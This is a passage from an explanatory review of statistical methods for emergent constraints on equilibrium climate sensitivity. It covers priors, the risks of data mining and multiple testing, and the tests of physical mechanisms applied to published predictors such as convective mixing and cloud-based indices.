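A moderate correlation narrows the range so little because the remaining scatter is proportional to √(1 − r²), which stays close to 1 until r is large. Even with a perfect measurement, halving the range requires a correlation of about 0.87. For the snow constraint, Bowman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86, and the observation reduced the standard deviation of the long-term feedback from 0.317 to 0.170 percentage points per degree. The central estimate hardly moved because the observed value was very close to the models' average. If the measurement error had been as large as the spread of the models, the same correlation would have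 reduced the standard deviation by only about a fifth.

### Noisy predictors, curves and shared code

Least squares assumes that each model's X is exact. When X comes from a finite simulation, it includes internal variability, which spreads the points sideways and makes the fitted line too flat, an effect called regression dilution. If the noise in X is half as large as the true spread between models, the fitted slope is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80%, of the true one. The estimate for the Earth is then too close to the models' average.

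Averaging several runs of each model reduces the noise. Another remedy is orthogonal distance regression, which allows for errors in both X and Y when it fits the line. A third approach, which Philip Sansom and Femke Nijsse's team developed independently, is a hierarchical model, meaning a statistical model with several layers. Williamson and colleagues write it as

X_mj ~ N(X_m, σ_I)

Y_m ~ N(a + bX_m, σ_f)

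where N stands for a normal distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. In the first layer, the predictor from run j of model m is the model's true value X_m plus internal variability of size σ_I. The second layer is the usual line, but it passes through the true values, which the method estimates at the same time as a and b. The Earth's record is also a single run with its own random weather, so σ_I enters again as part of the uncertainty in the observation. Nijsse's team used this method in 2020 to constrain TCR from the warming already observed.

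The fitted line can be curved. A curved fit narrows the range if the observation falls where the curve is shallow and widens it where the curve is steep. It also tends to make the distribution of Y lopsided. Annan and colleagues found that Ψ levels off at high sensitivities, which is a physical reason to expect a curve there. But a curve has more constants to estimate, and an ensemble of 20 models is often too small to determine them without help from theory.

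Shared code weakens every version of the calculation. Modelling groups borrow components from each other, and some submit several versions of one model, so 30 models may contain much less information than 30 independent ones. Schlund and colleagues treated the models as independent, as most papers do, while acknowledging that they clearly are not. This assumption makes the formula underestimate the uncertainty in the line and makes significance tests too favourable. Using one model from each centre, as Cox and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem because different centres also share code. Related models can still differ widely in Ψ and ECS, so it is unclear how large a correction to make.

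### The prior on climate sensitivity

Even when nobody mentions it, the standard calculation contains a Bayesian prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Schlund and colleagues point out that their calculation treats all values of X as equally likely beforehand and therefore, since the relationship is a straight line, all values of ECS. If an ECS near 8 K and one near 4 K fit the observation equally well, the calculation treats them as equally probable. The researchers accepted this because they were comparing two generations of models and did not need the exact ranges.

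Bowman and colleagues use the ensemble itself as the prior. Their method first pulls a noisy measurement towards the models' average, and then applies the line. The constrained standard deviation is

σ_Y √(1 − r² / (1 + σ_o²/σ_X²))

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of X and Y across the models. It can never exceed σ_Y, whereas the standard formula gives a range wider than the models' own if the measurement is poor enough.

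Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, object that using a regression to predict ECS from the observable quantity treats the ensemble as a credible forecast before anyone has looked at the observation. It also makes it very hard to obtain an answer well outside the models' range. They instead state an explicit prior on ECS and reverse the regression, so that ECS predicts the observable quantity. The reversed regression gives the probability of the actual observation for each possible ECS, and Bayes' theorem combines that with the prior. They argue that this direction makes physical sense because a planet's sensitivity affects how much its temperature changes.

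The choice matters most when the correlation is weak. Applied to the invented example, the three methods give:

| Method | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 3.54 ± 0.66 K | 3.66 ± 0.41 K |
| Models' spread as the prior | 3.52 ± 0.65 K | 3.63 ± 0.41 K |
| Reversed regression, all values of ECS equally likely | 3.97 ± 1.14 K | 3.74 ± 0.47 K |

At a correlation of 0.6, the reversed regression gives a wider range than the models' original range. The standard formula gives a result close to the models' mean and spread because a weak correlation flattens the regression line. If the correlation were zero, the line would be horizontal and the formula would return that mean and spread unchanged, as if they were evidence about the Earth.

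Renoult and colleagues found this effect in real data. Their predictor was the cooling of the tropics at the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, estimated at about 2.2 K from geological evidence. Their prior on ECS peaked at 2.5 K and had a long upper tail, with a 5 to 95% range of 0.5 to 28.7 K. In an older set of models, the correlation between tropical cooling and ECS was fairly strong, and their method gave an ECS of 1.0 to 4.5 K, similar to the least squares result. Adding the next generation of models weakened the correlation, and the range became 0.7 to 4.8 K with their method and 1.4 to 4.6 K with least squares. The newer models on their own showed no correlation, yet least squares still gave 1.3 to 5.6 K. Their method gave 0.7 to 5.5 K, which depended heavily on the prior.

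Predicting X from Y gives a different line from predicting Y from X, and Williamson and colleagues warn that using this reversed regression for the constraint introduces a bias. Renoult and colleagues reply that neither line is the correct one and that both ranges are informative. The choice matters little when the correlation is strong. When it is weak, the data alone do not determine the range, and reporting a single least-squares range hides how much of it comes from the method.

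### Whether the Earth lies on the models' line

All of these calculations assume that the line fitted to the models also applies to the Earth. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, examine what that assumption involves. (This is the statistician Daniel Williamson, whereas Mark Williamson led the 2020 review.)

Williamson and Sansom consider it indefensible to assume, as textbook regression does, that the models are independent random draws from a large population of possible models and that the Earth is one more draw. Modelling groups design their models deliberately and borrow from each other, and nobody can say which models the population would include.

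The weaker assumption that the models are exchangeable gives the same numbers. Two models are exchangeable if a researcher who knew only that they had the same X would have no reason to expect a higher ECS from one than from the other. This describes the researcher's knowledge, so it doesn't require random sampling. The assumption is often reasonable for models, but extending it to the Earth is much harder to justify, because it means that no process affecting ECS is missing from all the models or wrong in all of them. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, had already avoided that step in a study of Arctic warming with 13 models. They treated the models as "coexchangeable" with the Earth, which roughly means that the Earth is related to every model in the same way without being one of them.

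Williamson and Sansom solve this by giving the Earth its own line. The models' line is the best guess for it, but the intercept, slope and scatter can all differ. If every model lacked a process that would add 2 K to ECS, the Earth's intercept would be 2 K higher. A missing feedback that depended on X would change the slope. A line for the Earth is an odd idea because there is only one Earth, so they suggest thinking of it as the line that would result if modellers kept improving their models indefinitely.

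In its simplest form, the extra doubt is one more error term, σ_R, which the researcher sets by judgement:

standard deviation = √(σ_f² + σ_R² + b²σ_o²)

In the invented example with a correlation of 0.9, a σ_R of 0.5 K increases the uncertainty from 0.41 to 0.65 K, about the same as a correlation of 0.6 gave with σ_R = 0.

Few researchers could defend a particular value for such a term, so Williamson and Sansom show how to derive the extra uncertainties from a stated level of confidence that the relationship holds on Earth. If the confidence is 66%, they divide the remaining 34% equally and give the Earth's slope a 17% chance of having the opposite sign. For the temperature variability constraint of Cox and colleagues, which has a slope of 12.1, this raises the slope's standard deviation from 2.65 to about 12.7. They widen the intercept and scatter to match, using the IPCC's earlier range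 of 1.5 to 4.5 K as a guide to what someone would believe if the relationship did not exist.

With no added doubt, their method reproduces the published 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 K. With added doubt, the ranges are:

| Confidence that the relationship holds on Earth | 66% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.17 to 3.43 K | 1.21 to 4.39 K |
| 90% | 2.08 to 3.51 K | 0.89 to 4.70 K |
| 66% | 1.80 to 3.76 K | 0.19 to 5.40 K |
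| 50% | 1.53 to 4.06 K | −0.41 to 5.99 K |

The 66% range changes slowly because the observed Ψ is close to the middle of the models' values, where changing the slope of the line has little effect. The 95% range widens much more, which matters for anyone concerned with very high warming. At 66% confidence, the 95% range no longer excludes an ECS of 5 K. The negative values in the last row come from using a symmetrical bell curve, and Williamson and Sansom accept that a distribution with a longer upper tail might be more realistic for ECS.

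Some other constraints are more sensitive to doubt. For one based on how strongly air mixes in the lower atmosphere over tropical oceans, lowering confidence in the constraint to 66% widened the 66% range for climate sensitivity from 3.59–5.02 K to 2.61–6.04 K.

The central estimate for the Cox constraint stays at about 2.8 K in every row, even when the researcher thinks the relationship is as likely to be false as true. Someone with no reason to believe in a relationship would discard its central estimate as well as its narrow range. Williamson and Sansom therefore advise against using their procedure, even at low confidence, for a correlation found only by data mining, with no physical argument behind it.

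## Checking whether the correlation arose by chance

Data mining is the search for strong correlations among many quantities without a prior hypothesis. It is risky in climate science because an ensemble has a few dozen models at most, while each model outputs a huge number of quantities. Some of these will correlate with ECS by chance, which Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021) call inevitable in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*. Researchers therefore need to know how many strong correlations would arise by chance alone.

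### Correlations between random numbers

Williamson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy ensemble in which every model is a random number generator. Each model draws 100 independent outputs from a bell curve. These form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. For each pair, Williamson and colleagues calculate the correlation r across the models, as a researcher would for a real predictor and target.

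How often a strong correlation appears depends on the number of models, n. The standard t test converts r into

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares the result with a known distribution, which gives the probability that unrelated quantities would produce a value at least that large. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.7 gives a t of 2.8. A correlation stronger than that, positive or negative, arises by chance 2.4% of the time, or in about 120 of the 4,950 pairs. With 28 models, t is 5.0 and the probability falls to about 1 in 30,000, so most toy ensembles of that size would have no such pair.

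| Independent models | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.7 | Expected number in 4,950 tries | Expected number in 41,741 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 930 | 7,850 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 120 | 1,010 |
| 20 | 0.06% | 3 | 25 |
| 24 | 0.014% | 0.7 | 6 |
| 28 | 0.003% | 0.17 | 1.4 |

Adding outputs doesn't change the probability for any one pair, but it increases the number of strong correlations. The last column is for a search as large as the one Peter Caldwell's team carried out on real climate models.

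If researchers run 100 independent tests on unrelated quantities at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear significant by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. After 41,741 tests, a correlation would have to reach about 0.78 to be significant with 28 independent models, and about 0.86 with 20.

Most of the relationships found by data mining can be false, even if each one passes a test at the 90% confidence level. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 quantities, of which 10 really are related to ECS, and detects all 10. About 99 of the other 990 will also pass by chance, so about nine in ten of the apparent discoveries are false. That share is much higher than the roughly one in ten that Williamson and colleagues suggest, in a remark they admit is loose.

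### A search through 41,741 fields

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, automated the search by correlating the ECS of 28 CMIP5 models with 41,741 descriptions of the present climate, which they called fields. They built these by taking the average, year-to-year variation and seasonal swing of 48 variables in various latitude bands, seasons and layers of the atmosphere. Another team had earlier searched about 1,700 combinations of measures and regions but struggled to establish whether its results were significant.

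Caldwell's team first counted the fields whose correlation with ECS was stronger than 0.7 in either direction. Then they replaced the 28 ECS values with random numbers, counted again, and repeated this 1,000 times. They left the fields unchanged so that any similarities among them would affect the real and random counts alike. The real ECS values gave more strong correlations than 95% of the random sets, which suggested that some of the fields really could predict ECS.

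One flaw the team found in this test was that many fields overlap. Temperatures well above the surface in the tropics, for example, are closely related to many other tropical quantities, so if they happened to correlate with ECS, many other fields would too. The flow of heat from the surface near the North Pole resembles few other fields, so a chance correlation there would add little to the count. The count therefore depends on how many versions of each pattern the researchers happened to include.

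To see how much this overlap mattered, Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly found the two most similar fields and discarded one of them at random. The number of strong correlations fell, which showed that overlap had inflated it, but it still seemed too high to be due to chance.

### Why related models mislead the test

The apparent significance came from similarities among the models. Suppose an ensemble consists of 20 independent models and exact copies of eight of them. A copy has the same ECS and present climate as its original, so it adds no evidence. Chance alone would produce at least 25 strong correlations among 41,741 fields, as the table shows for 20 models. But the simple test gives each of the 28 models, including the copies, its own random number, so it yields an expected number of only 1.4. The ensemble would therefore seem to have about 18 times as many strong correlations as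 expected by chance, even if none of the fields predicted ECS.

Caldwell and colleagues ran a similar test on the real ensemble, removing the eight most closely related models and then adding random copies of the remaining 20. The copies did not change the number of strong correlations with ECS. In the random comparison, however, that number kept falling as closely related models were added, which made the real count look more impressive than it was.

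Removing the first few related models from the original 28 also barely changed the real count, so the team estimated that the ensemble contained about 24 independent models. With 24 models, the real count was at roughly the 95th percentile of the random counts, which made the result borderline.

For a better test, they replaced the models with independent "meta-models":

1. They calculated how closely each model correlated with every other, which gave a table of 28 rows and 28 columns.
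2. From this table they extracted its empirical orthogonal functions, a set of patterns that are uncorrelated with one another. Each pattern assigns a weight to every model.
3. They used each set of weights to blend the original models into one meta-model. They kept fewer than 28 of these to allow for the similarities among the models.
4. They blended the ECS values and the fields with the same weights, and counted the strong correlations between the blended quantities.
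5. They replaced the blended ECS values with random numbers 1,000 times and compared the counts.

Nobody knows exactly how many independent models the ensemble contains, so the team repeated the test for every reasonable number. The real count was always below the 95th percentile of the random counts, so the excess disappeared and chance could explain all 41,741 relationships.

Many studies take the simpler precaution of checking that a result holds when they keep only one run of each model. *The Link between Gulf Stream Precipitation and European Blocking* (2024), which relates rainfall over the Gulf Stream to persistent high-pressure systems over Europe, pools runs from many models and finds that the correlations barely change under this check. But the paper acknowledges that different models are not generally independent either, and that this can bias any multi-model analysis, even one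 that uses a single run of each model.

A single unusual model can also create a correlation. Suppose nine models show no correlation between X and Y, and a tenth lies five standard deviations above their average in both. The correlation across all ten is then 0.71. Bracegirdle and Stephenson, who tested constraints on Arctic warming, list overly influential models among the causes of spurious constraints. Researchers can look for such models by refitting the line with one model left out at a time.

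### What a search can miss

Caldwell and colleagues tested whether there were more strong correlations than chance would produce. One real predictor among several chance correlations would not have raised the total noticeably, so some feature of the present climate could still predict ECS despite their result.

Weaker relationships are even harder to find. A field with a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance in ECS. The team thought it unlikely that any single aspect of the present climate controls so much of the future warming, given how complex the climate is. A correlation of 0.4 might be more realistic, but with 28 independent models, more than 1,400 of the 41,741 fields would reach that level by chance, and a search could not distinguish a real relationship from these.

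The team still recommended the full list of the strongest correlations from their data mining as a starting point for physical research. The best of these correlations involved the Southern Ocean.

### Stating the hypothesis first

Caldwell and colleagues consider an ordinary t test sufficient when a researcher predicts a relationship before looking at the data, because the researcher has made only one attempt. Cox and colleagues, for example, derived the temperature variability constraint from theory and found a correlation of 0.77 across 16 models. If the models were independent, unrelated quantities would correlate that strongly only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the result is strong evidence of a real relationship. A search through 41,741 fields with 16 models would produce about 20 such correlations by chance, so finding one that way would be almost no evidence.

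An explanation proposed after the correlation is found is much less convincing. Many parts of the climate affect each other, so an expert can often think of a plausible link between a predictor and ECS, and researchers look for one only when the correlation is already strong. If they would have found an equally good explanation for a different predictor, the explanation does little to rule out chance. It becomes useful when researchers can use it to make further predictions and test them.

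*A Bit More Sensitive…*, by the climate scientists Mann and Schmidt (2014), describes a talk in which Caldwell warned that data mining was likely to produce many false positives. It contrasts this with work by Steven Sherwood's team, which began with a physical process, the mixing of air between the lowest part of the atmosphere and the layers above. Researchers already had reason to think this mixing affected low clouds, and through them ECS.

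Caldwell and colleagues also suggest looking for constraints on individual feedbacks, as Hall and Qu did for snow. A single feedback is closer to a physical process than ECS is, so researchers can more easily say in advance what should predict it.

### Choices made along the way

Researchers who start with a hypothesis test fewer correlations, but they rarely test only one. For example, Sherwood's team proposed three measures of mixing, and Williamson and colleagues discuss only the one that appears most robust. With three independent measures, the probability that at least one passes a 5% significance test by chance is 14%.

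Researchers also have to choose a region, a season, a period and a set of models. Five regions, four seasons, three periods and two sets of models give 120 versions of the same correlation. If the versions were independent, about six would pass a 5% test by chance. They actually overlap, so the effective number of attempts is smaller, but a test that assumes one attempt still overstates the evidence.

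Adjusting an analysis until the result is significant is called p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. Williamson and colleagues note that a researcher might stop collecting data as soon as the p-value is low enough, or switch to a test that counts only correlations in one direction. Rainfall offers many opportunities for p-hacking because a researcher can examine anything from a short downpour to averages over decades. P-hacking can be unintentional, since each choice may seem reasonable at the time.

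Some predictors are very specific. One constraint on ECS used relative humidity from May to August in parts of the subtropics. There may be a good physical reason for such a choice, but the final correlation doesn't show how many other months and regions would have worked equally well. That predictor worked in CMIP3 but, as Caldwell and colleagues note, failed in CMIP5.

Even the constraint of Cox and colleagues involved such choices, including how wide to make the window and which models to include. With the six models that critics added, the correlation is about 0.65. Across 22 independent models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation that strong only about once in 1,000 attempts, so chance remains an unlikely explanation.

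It is often impossible to count how many correlations were tested before one was reported. Sanderson and colleagues refer to constraints that come from data mining "either transparently or otherwise". Many teams also analyse the same public CMIP output, and unsuccessful attempts are less likely to be published. Ragone and Lucarini note that machine learning now supplements the older statistical methods. An algorithm that searches combinations of variables may try far more candidates than a person could, and a t test on the best combination does not account for the others.

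Williamson and colleagues describe a partial remedy that Christopher Bretherton and Peter Caldwell proposed in 2020, which is to multiply the relationship's unexplained variance by a chosen factor. In the invented example from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.9, the constrained ECS was 3.66 ± 0.41 K. Doubling the unexplained variance while keeping the same line widens this to 3.66 ± 0.54 K. This is a reasonable allowance for a real relationship that looks stronger than it is. It doesn't help if the relationship is entirely accidental, because the central estimate still comes from a meaningless line. Researchers must also use their judgement to choose the factor.

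### The case for searching anyway

Williamson and colleagues defend data mining by comparing it to the discovery of teleconnections, links between the weather in distant places. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, changes the odds of particular weather across the tropics and elsewhere during the following season. Many teleconnections also involve delays of months, so researchers are unlikely to find them by intuition and may have to search for correlations. There may be equally unexpected links between the present climate and its future response.

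A forecaster who discovers a teleconnection can test it on every later season, which soon exposes accidental links. Researchers can't test a constraint on ECS this way, so they have to rely on indirect checks, such as physical evidence and new models.

In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, Hall, Cox and colleagues nevertheless argue that journals should publish purely statistical relationships, provided they are labelled as proposed rather than confirmed constraints. Publication gives other researchers an incentive to look for the mechanism, which may take years to find. Their example is a correlation between ECS and errors in how models simulate the main band of tropical rain. Many processes affect both quantities. There was no obvious connection between them when the correlation was published, but researchers have since begun to investigate a possible one.

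Sometimes researchers can't investigate a mechanism because the modelling groups didn't save the necessary output. Williamson and colleagues recommend keeping such relationships as candidates and asking the groups to save the missing quantities in future runs. Until someone has investigated the mechanism, a mined correlation justifies further research but should not be used to narrow the range of ECS.

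## Tracing the correlation to a physical process

In this field, a mechanism is a chain of cause and effect that explains why models with a high X also have a high Y. The chain for snow is short, because the same melting occurs every spring and over centuries. The chain for ECS is usually longer. The predictor has to be connected to a process that changes clouds as the climate warms, and the change in clouds has to alter the energy budget by amounts that differ widely between models. A correlation between X and ECS relates only the two ends of this chain, so researchers have to test the links separately.

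### From a proposed to a confirmed constraint

Hall and colleagues call a constraint "proposed" while it rests only on a correlation, and "confirmed" once researchers have shown that a mechanism in the models produces the correlation. They treat confirmation as a matter of degree because researchers can probably never confirm a constraint completely. Three kinds of evidence count towards confirmation.

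The most basic test of an emergent constraint is whether a plausible mechanism explains the correlation. For example, when clouds outside the tropics warm, more of their particles are liquid drops rather than ice crystals. The drops are usually smaller than the crystals and rain out less easily, so the clouds become thicker and reflect more sunlight. Observations of real clouds had already pointed to this behaviour before researchers noticed that, across the CMIP5 models, the brightening in warm spells today correlated with the brightening under long-term warming.

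Verification requires more work, because researchers have to show that the mechanism operates in the models. They can trace its steps through detailed model output, as they have for snow and cloud brightening, or derive the relationship from simpler equations. Verification is easiest when X and Y measure the same process on two timescales, and much harder when Y is ECS, which depends on many feedbacks at once.

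An out-of-sample test can provide indirect evidence of a physical mechanism. If the correlation reappears in models that weren't used to find it, a mechanism probably exists, even if nobody has identified it. Hall and colleagues take the correlation's disappearance as a strong sign that the constraint is unusable. A confirmed constraint can return to the proposed category if someone finds a flaw in the supporting research.

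Governments have to make decisions before constraints are fully confirmed, so Hall and colleagues would use partly confirmed ones, provided that the stated likelihood reflects how far confirmation has progressed. They defend the IPCC's 2013 treatment of Arctic sea ice on these grounds. The IPCC selected the models that best matched four observed features of the ice, and judged that under high emissions the Arctic Ocean would likely be almost free of ice in September before mid-century, about two decades earlier than the average of all the models. Nobody had analysed the mechanisms in detail, but the predictors and the target all described the same ice. Predictors of ECS are seldom so closely related to what they predict.

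### How mixing dries low clouds

Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne (2014), in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing*, worked out an unusually detailed mechanism for ECS. The mechanism involves the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere, where much of the low cloud over the oceans forms from moisture that evaporates from the sea below. Low clouds cool the planet strongly because they reflect sunlight while trapping little infrared radiation.

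Air that rises out of the boundary layer carries moisture away. Some of it rises high in storm clouds, loses most of its water as rain and sinks again. The rest flows out sideways only a few kilometres up and keeps much more of its vapour. This shallow route, which Sherwood and colleagues call lower-tropospheric mixing, removes a large amount of moisture while producing very little rain.

The difference matters because the atmosphere's energy budget limits the growth of rainfall, and therefore of evaporation, to about 2% per degree of warming, but doesn't limit shallow mixing in this way. Warmer air holds more vapour, so if the air keeps circulating at the same rate, shallow mixing carries 5 to 7% more moisture per degree. The boundary layer's loss of moisture then grows faster than its supply, so the layer dries out, low cloud shrinks and the sea absorbs more sunlight.

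The effect is larger in models that start with more mixing. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaporation supplies 100 units of moisture and increases by 8 units when the climate warms by 4 degrees. In a model where mixing initially removes 20 units, growth of 6% per degree adds about 5 units to the loss, which is less than the increase in evaporation. If mixing initially removes 60 units, the same growth rate adds about 14. The second model loses more low cloud and should have a higher ECS.

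Sherwood and colleagues measured the mixing with two indices, S and D. S is for mixing too small for the model's grid boxes, which has to be inferred from the air just above the boundary layer. Air that has arrived there by the shallow route is cool and humid, whereas air that has rained out and sunk is warmer and drier. The index compares the air at two levels, roughly 1.5 and 3 km up, in the parts of the tropics where air rises most strongly:

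S = ½ (ΔR / 100% − ΔT / 9 K)

ΔR and ΔT are the changes in relative humidity and temperature from the lower level to the upper one. If humidity falls by 10 percentage points and temperature by 9 K, S is 0.45. If humidity falls by 20 points and temperature by 7 K, S is 0.29, which indicates weaker mixing.

D describes larger circulations, which the models simulate explicitly, over the tropical oceans from the central Pacific eastwards to the Atlantic. It is the amount of rising air that flows out sideways at low levels, divided by the amount that rises through the middle of the troposphere (the troposphere is the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere). If 10 units of air rise out of the boundary layer and 7 of them continue upwards, the other 3 flow out at low levels and D is 3/7, or 0.43.

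Across 43 models from CMIP3 and CMIP5, S and D each explained about a quarter of the variance in ECS. They were uncorrelated with each other, so their sum explained about half (r = 0.68).

Earth's S, measured by weather balloons, was near the middle of the models' range. Its D, estimated from reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a model), was near the top. All 15 models with an ECS below 3 K had a combined index below the observed range. Sherwood and colleagues therefore inferred a most likely ECS of about 4 K and a lower limit of about 3 K. The limit has no stated probability because it marks where models stop matching the observations. The team cautioned that the value of D was uncertain and that a feedback missing from every model would change the estimate.

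Sherwood and colleagues also tested several steps in this process, using experiments in which modellers warmed the sea surface by 4 K. Among nine models, those with a higher S in the present climate had a larger increase in drying, with a correlation of 0.79. The equivalent correlation for D was only 0.46. They estimated that a spread in drying of about 3 watts per square metre per degree could account for the models' disagreement about cloud feedback, and the spread from small-scale mixing alone came close to that.

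The evidence for the last link, from drying to cloud, was weaker. In models of the atmosphere alone, the combined index correlated at 0.65 with the change in how much sunlight tropical clouds reflect, but in a group of models with a full ocean the correlation was only 0.25. Vial, Bony and colleagues examined this link directly in *Coupling between lower-tropospheric convective mixing and low-level clouds* (2016) by running a single column of one model's atmosphere with two different convection schemes. Stronger mixing reduced low cloud, but the rate varied greatly with conditions.

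### Splitting ECS into its parts

*Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) examines 19 published constraints and presents a general test of whether a predictor correlates with ECS for the proposed reason.

They started from Charney's formula, ECS = Q/λ, in which each feedback that strengthens warming lowers λ. For modest differences between models, the formula is close to a sum:

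ECS ≈ Q̄/λ̄ + Q′/λ̄ + (Q̄/λ̄²) Σ f_i′

A bar marks the average over all models, and a prime marks one model's departure from it. The f_i are the separate feedbacks from water vapour, surface albedo, the increase in infrared radiation the planet emits as it warms, the change in how quickly air cools with height (the lapse rate), and the effects of clouds on sunlight (shortwave) and infrared radiation (longwave). If Q̄ is 4 and λ̄ is 1.25, the average ECS is 3.2 K, and a model whose cloud feedback is 0.2 above average has an ECS about 0.5 K higher. The exact formula gives 0.6 K. Caldwell and colleagues kept the errors from this approximation as separate terms and found that they contributed little.

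Once ECS is a sum of terms T_j, its correlation with a predictor is a sum as well:

corr(X, ECS) = Σ_j [σ(T_j) / σ(ECS)] corr(X, T_j)

Each term contributes its correlation with X multiplied by a weight, which is larger for terms that vary more between models. In CMIP5 the weight was 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for the forcing, 0.43 for water vapour and lapse rate together, and 0.32 for albedo. A correlation of 0.5 with the cloud term therefore adds 0.61 to X's correlation with ECS, while the same correlation with the albedo term adds only 0.16. The weight for clouds can exceed 1 because other terms, such as the lapse rate, tend to offset the cloud term.

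For the large-scale mixing index D, clouds contributed 0.46, the forcing −0.15 and everything else 0.09, which add up to a correlation of 0.40 with ECS. Caldwell and colleagues then split each term by location.

To be credible, a constraint had to keep its correlation when the ensemble changed, and that correlation had to come mainly from the process and region in the original explanation. As a rule of thumb, the largest term had to be at least twice the size of any other, because a mechanism that works through a complicated mixture of feedbacks is hard to believe.

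### Four of nineteen

Only four constraints passed: D, two from Brient and co-workers, and one from Zhai's team. The last column of the table gives the most each could narrow the models' spread in ECS, calculated using √(1 − r²) and assuming a perfect measurement.

| Predictor | Correlation with ECS in CMIP5 | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood) | 0.40 | 8% |
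| Share of low tropical clouds that are very shallow (Brient) | 0.38 | 8% |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature, at 20 to 40° latitude (Zhai) | −0.73 | 32% |
| Response of low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature, in the tropics (Brient and Schneider) | −0.71 | 30% |

Even with credible mechanisms, the first two constraints would barely narrow the range. The result for cloud shallowness is also fragile, because its correlation with ECS fell from 0.38 to 0.05 when Caldwell and colleagues used only models that passed a check on their radiation calculations. They considered all their verdicts tentative because the ensembles were so small.

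Six constraints were not credible. One was the southern hemisphere's energy balance, which Trenberth and Fasullo had proposed using CMIP3. Most models have too little cloud over the Southern Ocean, so they can gain more as the climate warms, which limits the warming. Models with more realistic cloud should gain less and have a higher ECS. The correlation was −0.73 in the original study but −0.22 in CMIP5. Grise's team had already found that even in CMIP3 the correlation came as much from subtropical clouds as from the Southern Ocean.

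The size of the seasonal temperature cycle also failed. It should indicate how strongly a model responds to any change in heating, but its correlation with ECS was −0.36 in CMIP3 and +0.35 in CMIP5. Two humidity predictors, including the subtropical measure mentioned earlier, failed too, and neither had a clear mechanism.

The other two failures were S and the combined index S + D. In CMIP5, S correlated with ECS mainly through terms other than shortwave cloud feedback, contrary to the proposed mechanism. The sum had a higher correlation with ECS (0.65) than either index alone, but Caldwell and colleagues rejected it because only D worked as described. This weakens the estimate of 4 K, which came from the sum. D alone still favours a high ECS, because only models with an ECS above 3.4 K match its observed value, but it explains just 16% of the variance.

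Three more cases were ambiguous. The response of subtropical low cloud to sea temperature, which Qu's team had studied, affected ECS through cloud cover as expected, but in the CMIP5 models changes in how strongly the clouds scattered sunlight cancelled the effect. Lipat's team had used the southern edge of the Hadley cell, the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The expected region contributed to the correlation with ECS, but other regions contributed more. The temperature variability constraint of Cox and colleagues could not be judged this way, because its theory does not depend on any particular feedback. The remaining six constraints had no mechanism clear enough to test.

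The regional test was less strict for constraints with vaguer proposed explanations. Clouds contributed more to D's correlation over the western Pacific than over the oceans where D is calculated. D still passed, partly because its proposed explanation did not specify where the clouds should change.

### One cloud signal behind many predictors

For most of the 19 predictors, the correlation with ECS came mainly from clouds, and usually from shortwave cloud feedback. This is partly because shortwave cloud feedback causes most of the differences in ECS between models, so anything that correlates strongly with ECS will probably correlate with it too. The same reasoning partly explains why nearly every predictor's correlation came from the same regions, above all the tropical Pacific, where the models' clouds differ most.

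The test is therefore better at rejecting mechanisms than at confirming them. If a predictor correlated strongly with ECS by accident, it would probably also correlate with shortwave cloud feedback, and a cloud-based explanation would appear to pass the test. Even for Ψ, the temperature variability predictor, most of the correlation with ECS comes from this feedback, although its derivation doesn't involve clouds. Ψ also correlates at 0.8 with the seasonal cloud response that Zhai's team used.

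Caldwell and colleagues found 64 significant correlations between pairs of predictors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Some correlation is inevitable because researchers chose all these predictors for their correlation with ECS. Two predictors that each correlate at 0.7 with ECS, and are otherwise unrelated, will correlate at about 0.5 with each other. But the predictors most strongly correlated with ECS were not noticeably more correlated with each other than the rest were, so the team concluded that many predictors also share physical causes.

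The clearest group concerns clouds in the southern hemisphere. It consists of the hemisphere's energy balance, the southern edge of the Hadley cell, and two measures of the contrast between clouds in warm and cold regions, one from Volodin and one from Siler's team. Every pair in the group has a correlation of at least 0.5, and the two cloud-contrast measures correlate with each other at 0.8. All four may reflect a single mechanism.

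Averaging four constraints would halve the error if their errors were independent and the same size. But if all four measure the same cloud pattern, they share any mistake in how the models connect that pattern to ECS, and averaging can't remove it. This problem affects the four credible constraints. They all imply a higher ECS than the CMIP5 average, but they also all concern tropical low clouds, and two have the same proposed mechanism. Caldwell and colleagues could not tell whether the four measure one process repeatedly or several processes that each add to ECS, so they did not combine the constraints into an estimate.

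### A correlation that survives without an explanation

Volodin's constraint is puzzling because it has passed tests that constraints with better physical explanations have failed. Its predictor, published in 2008, is the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes (36 to 56°S). Models with relatively little cloud in the tropics and a lot in the southern midlatitudes tend to have a higher ECS. The correlation was −0.82 in 18 CMIP3 models. When Caldwell and colleagues recalculated five older constraints for CMIP5, only Volodin's kept a strong correlation, at −0.60 in 27 models. If the models were independent, unrelated quantities would correlate that strongly only about once in 1,000 attempts, and this was a single test of an already published relationship.

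Volodin suggested that clouds thin out towards the equator because the sea is warmer there, and that warming of the whole ocean will thin them in the same way. Caldwell and colleagues doubted this, because atmospheric circulation also affects where clouds form. Siler's team later refined the measure by using sea temperature instead of latitude, but the correlation with ECS was no stronger.

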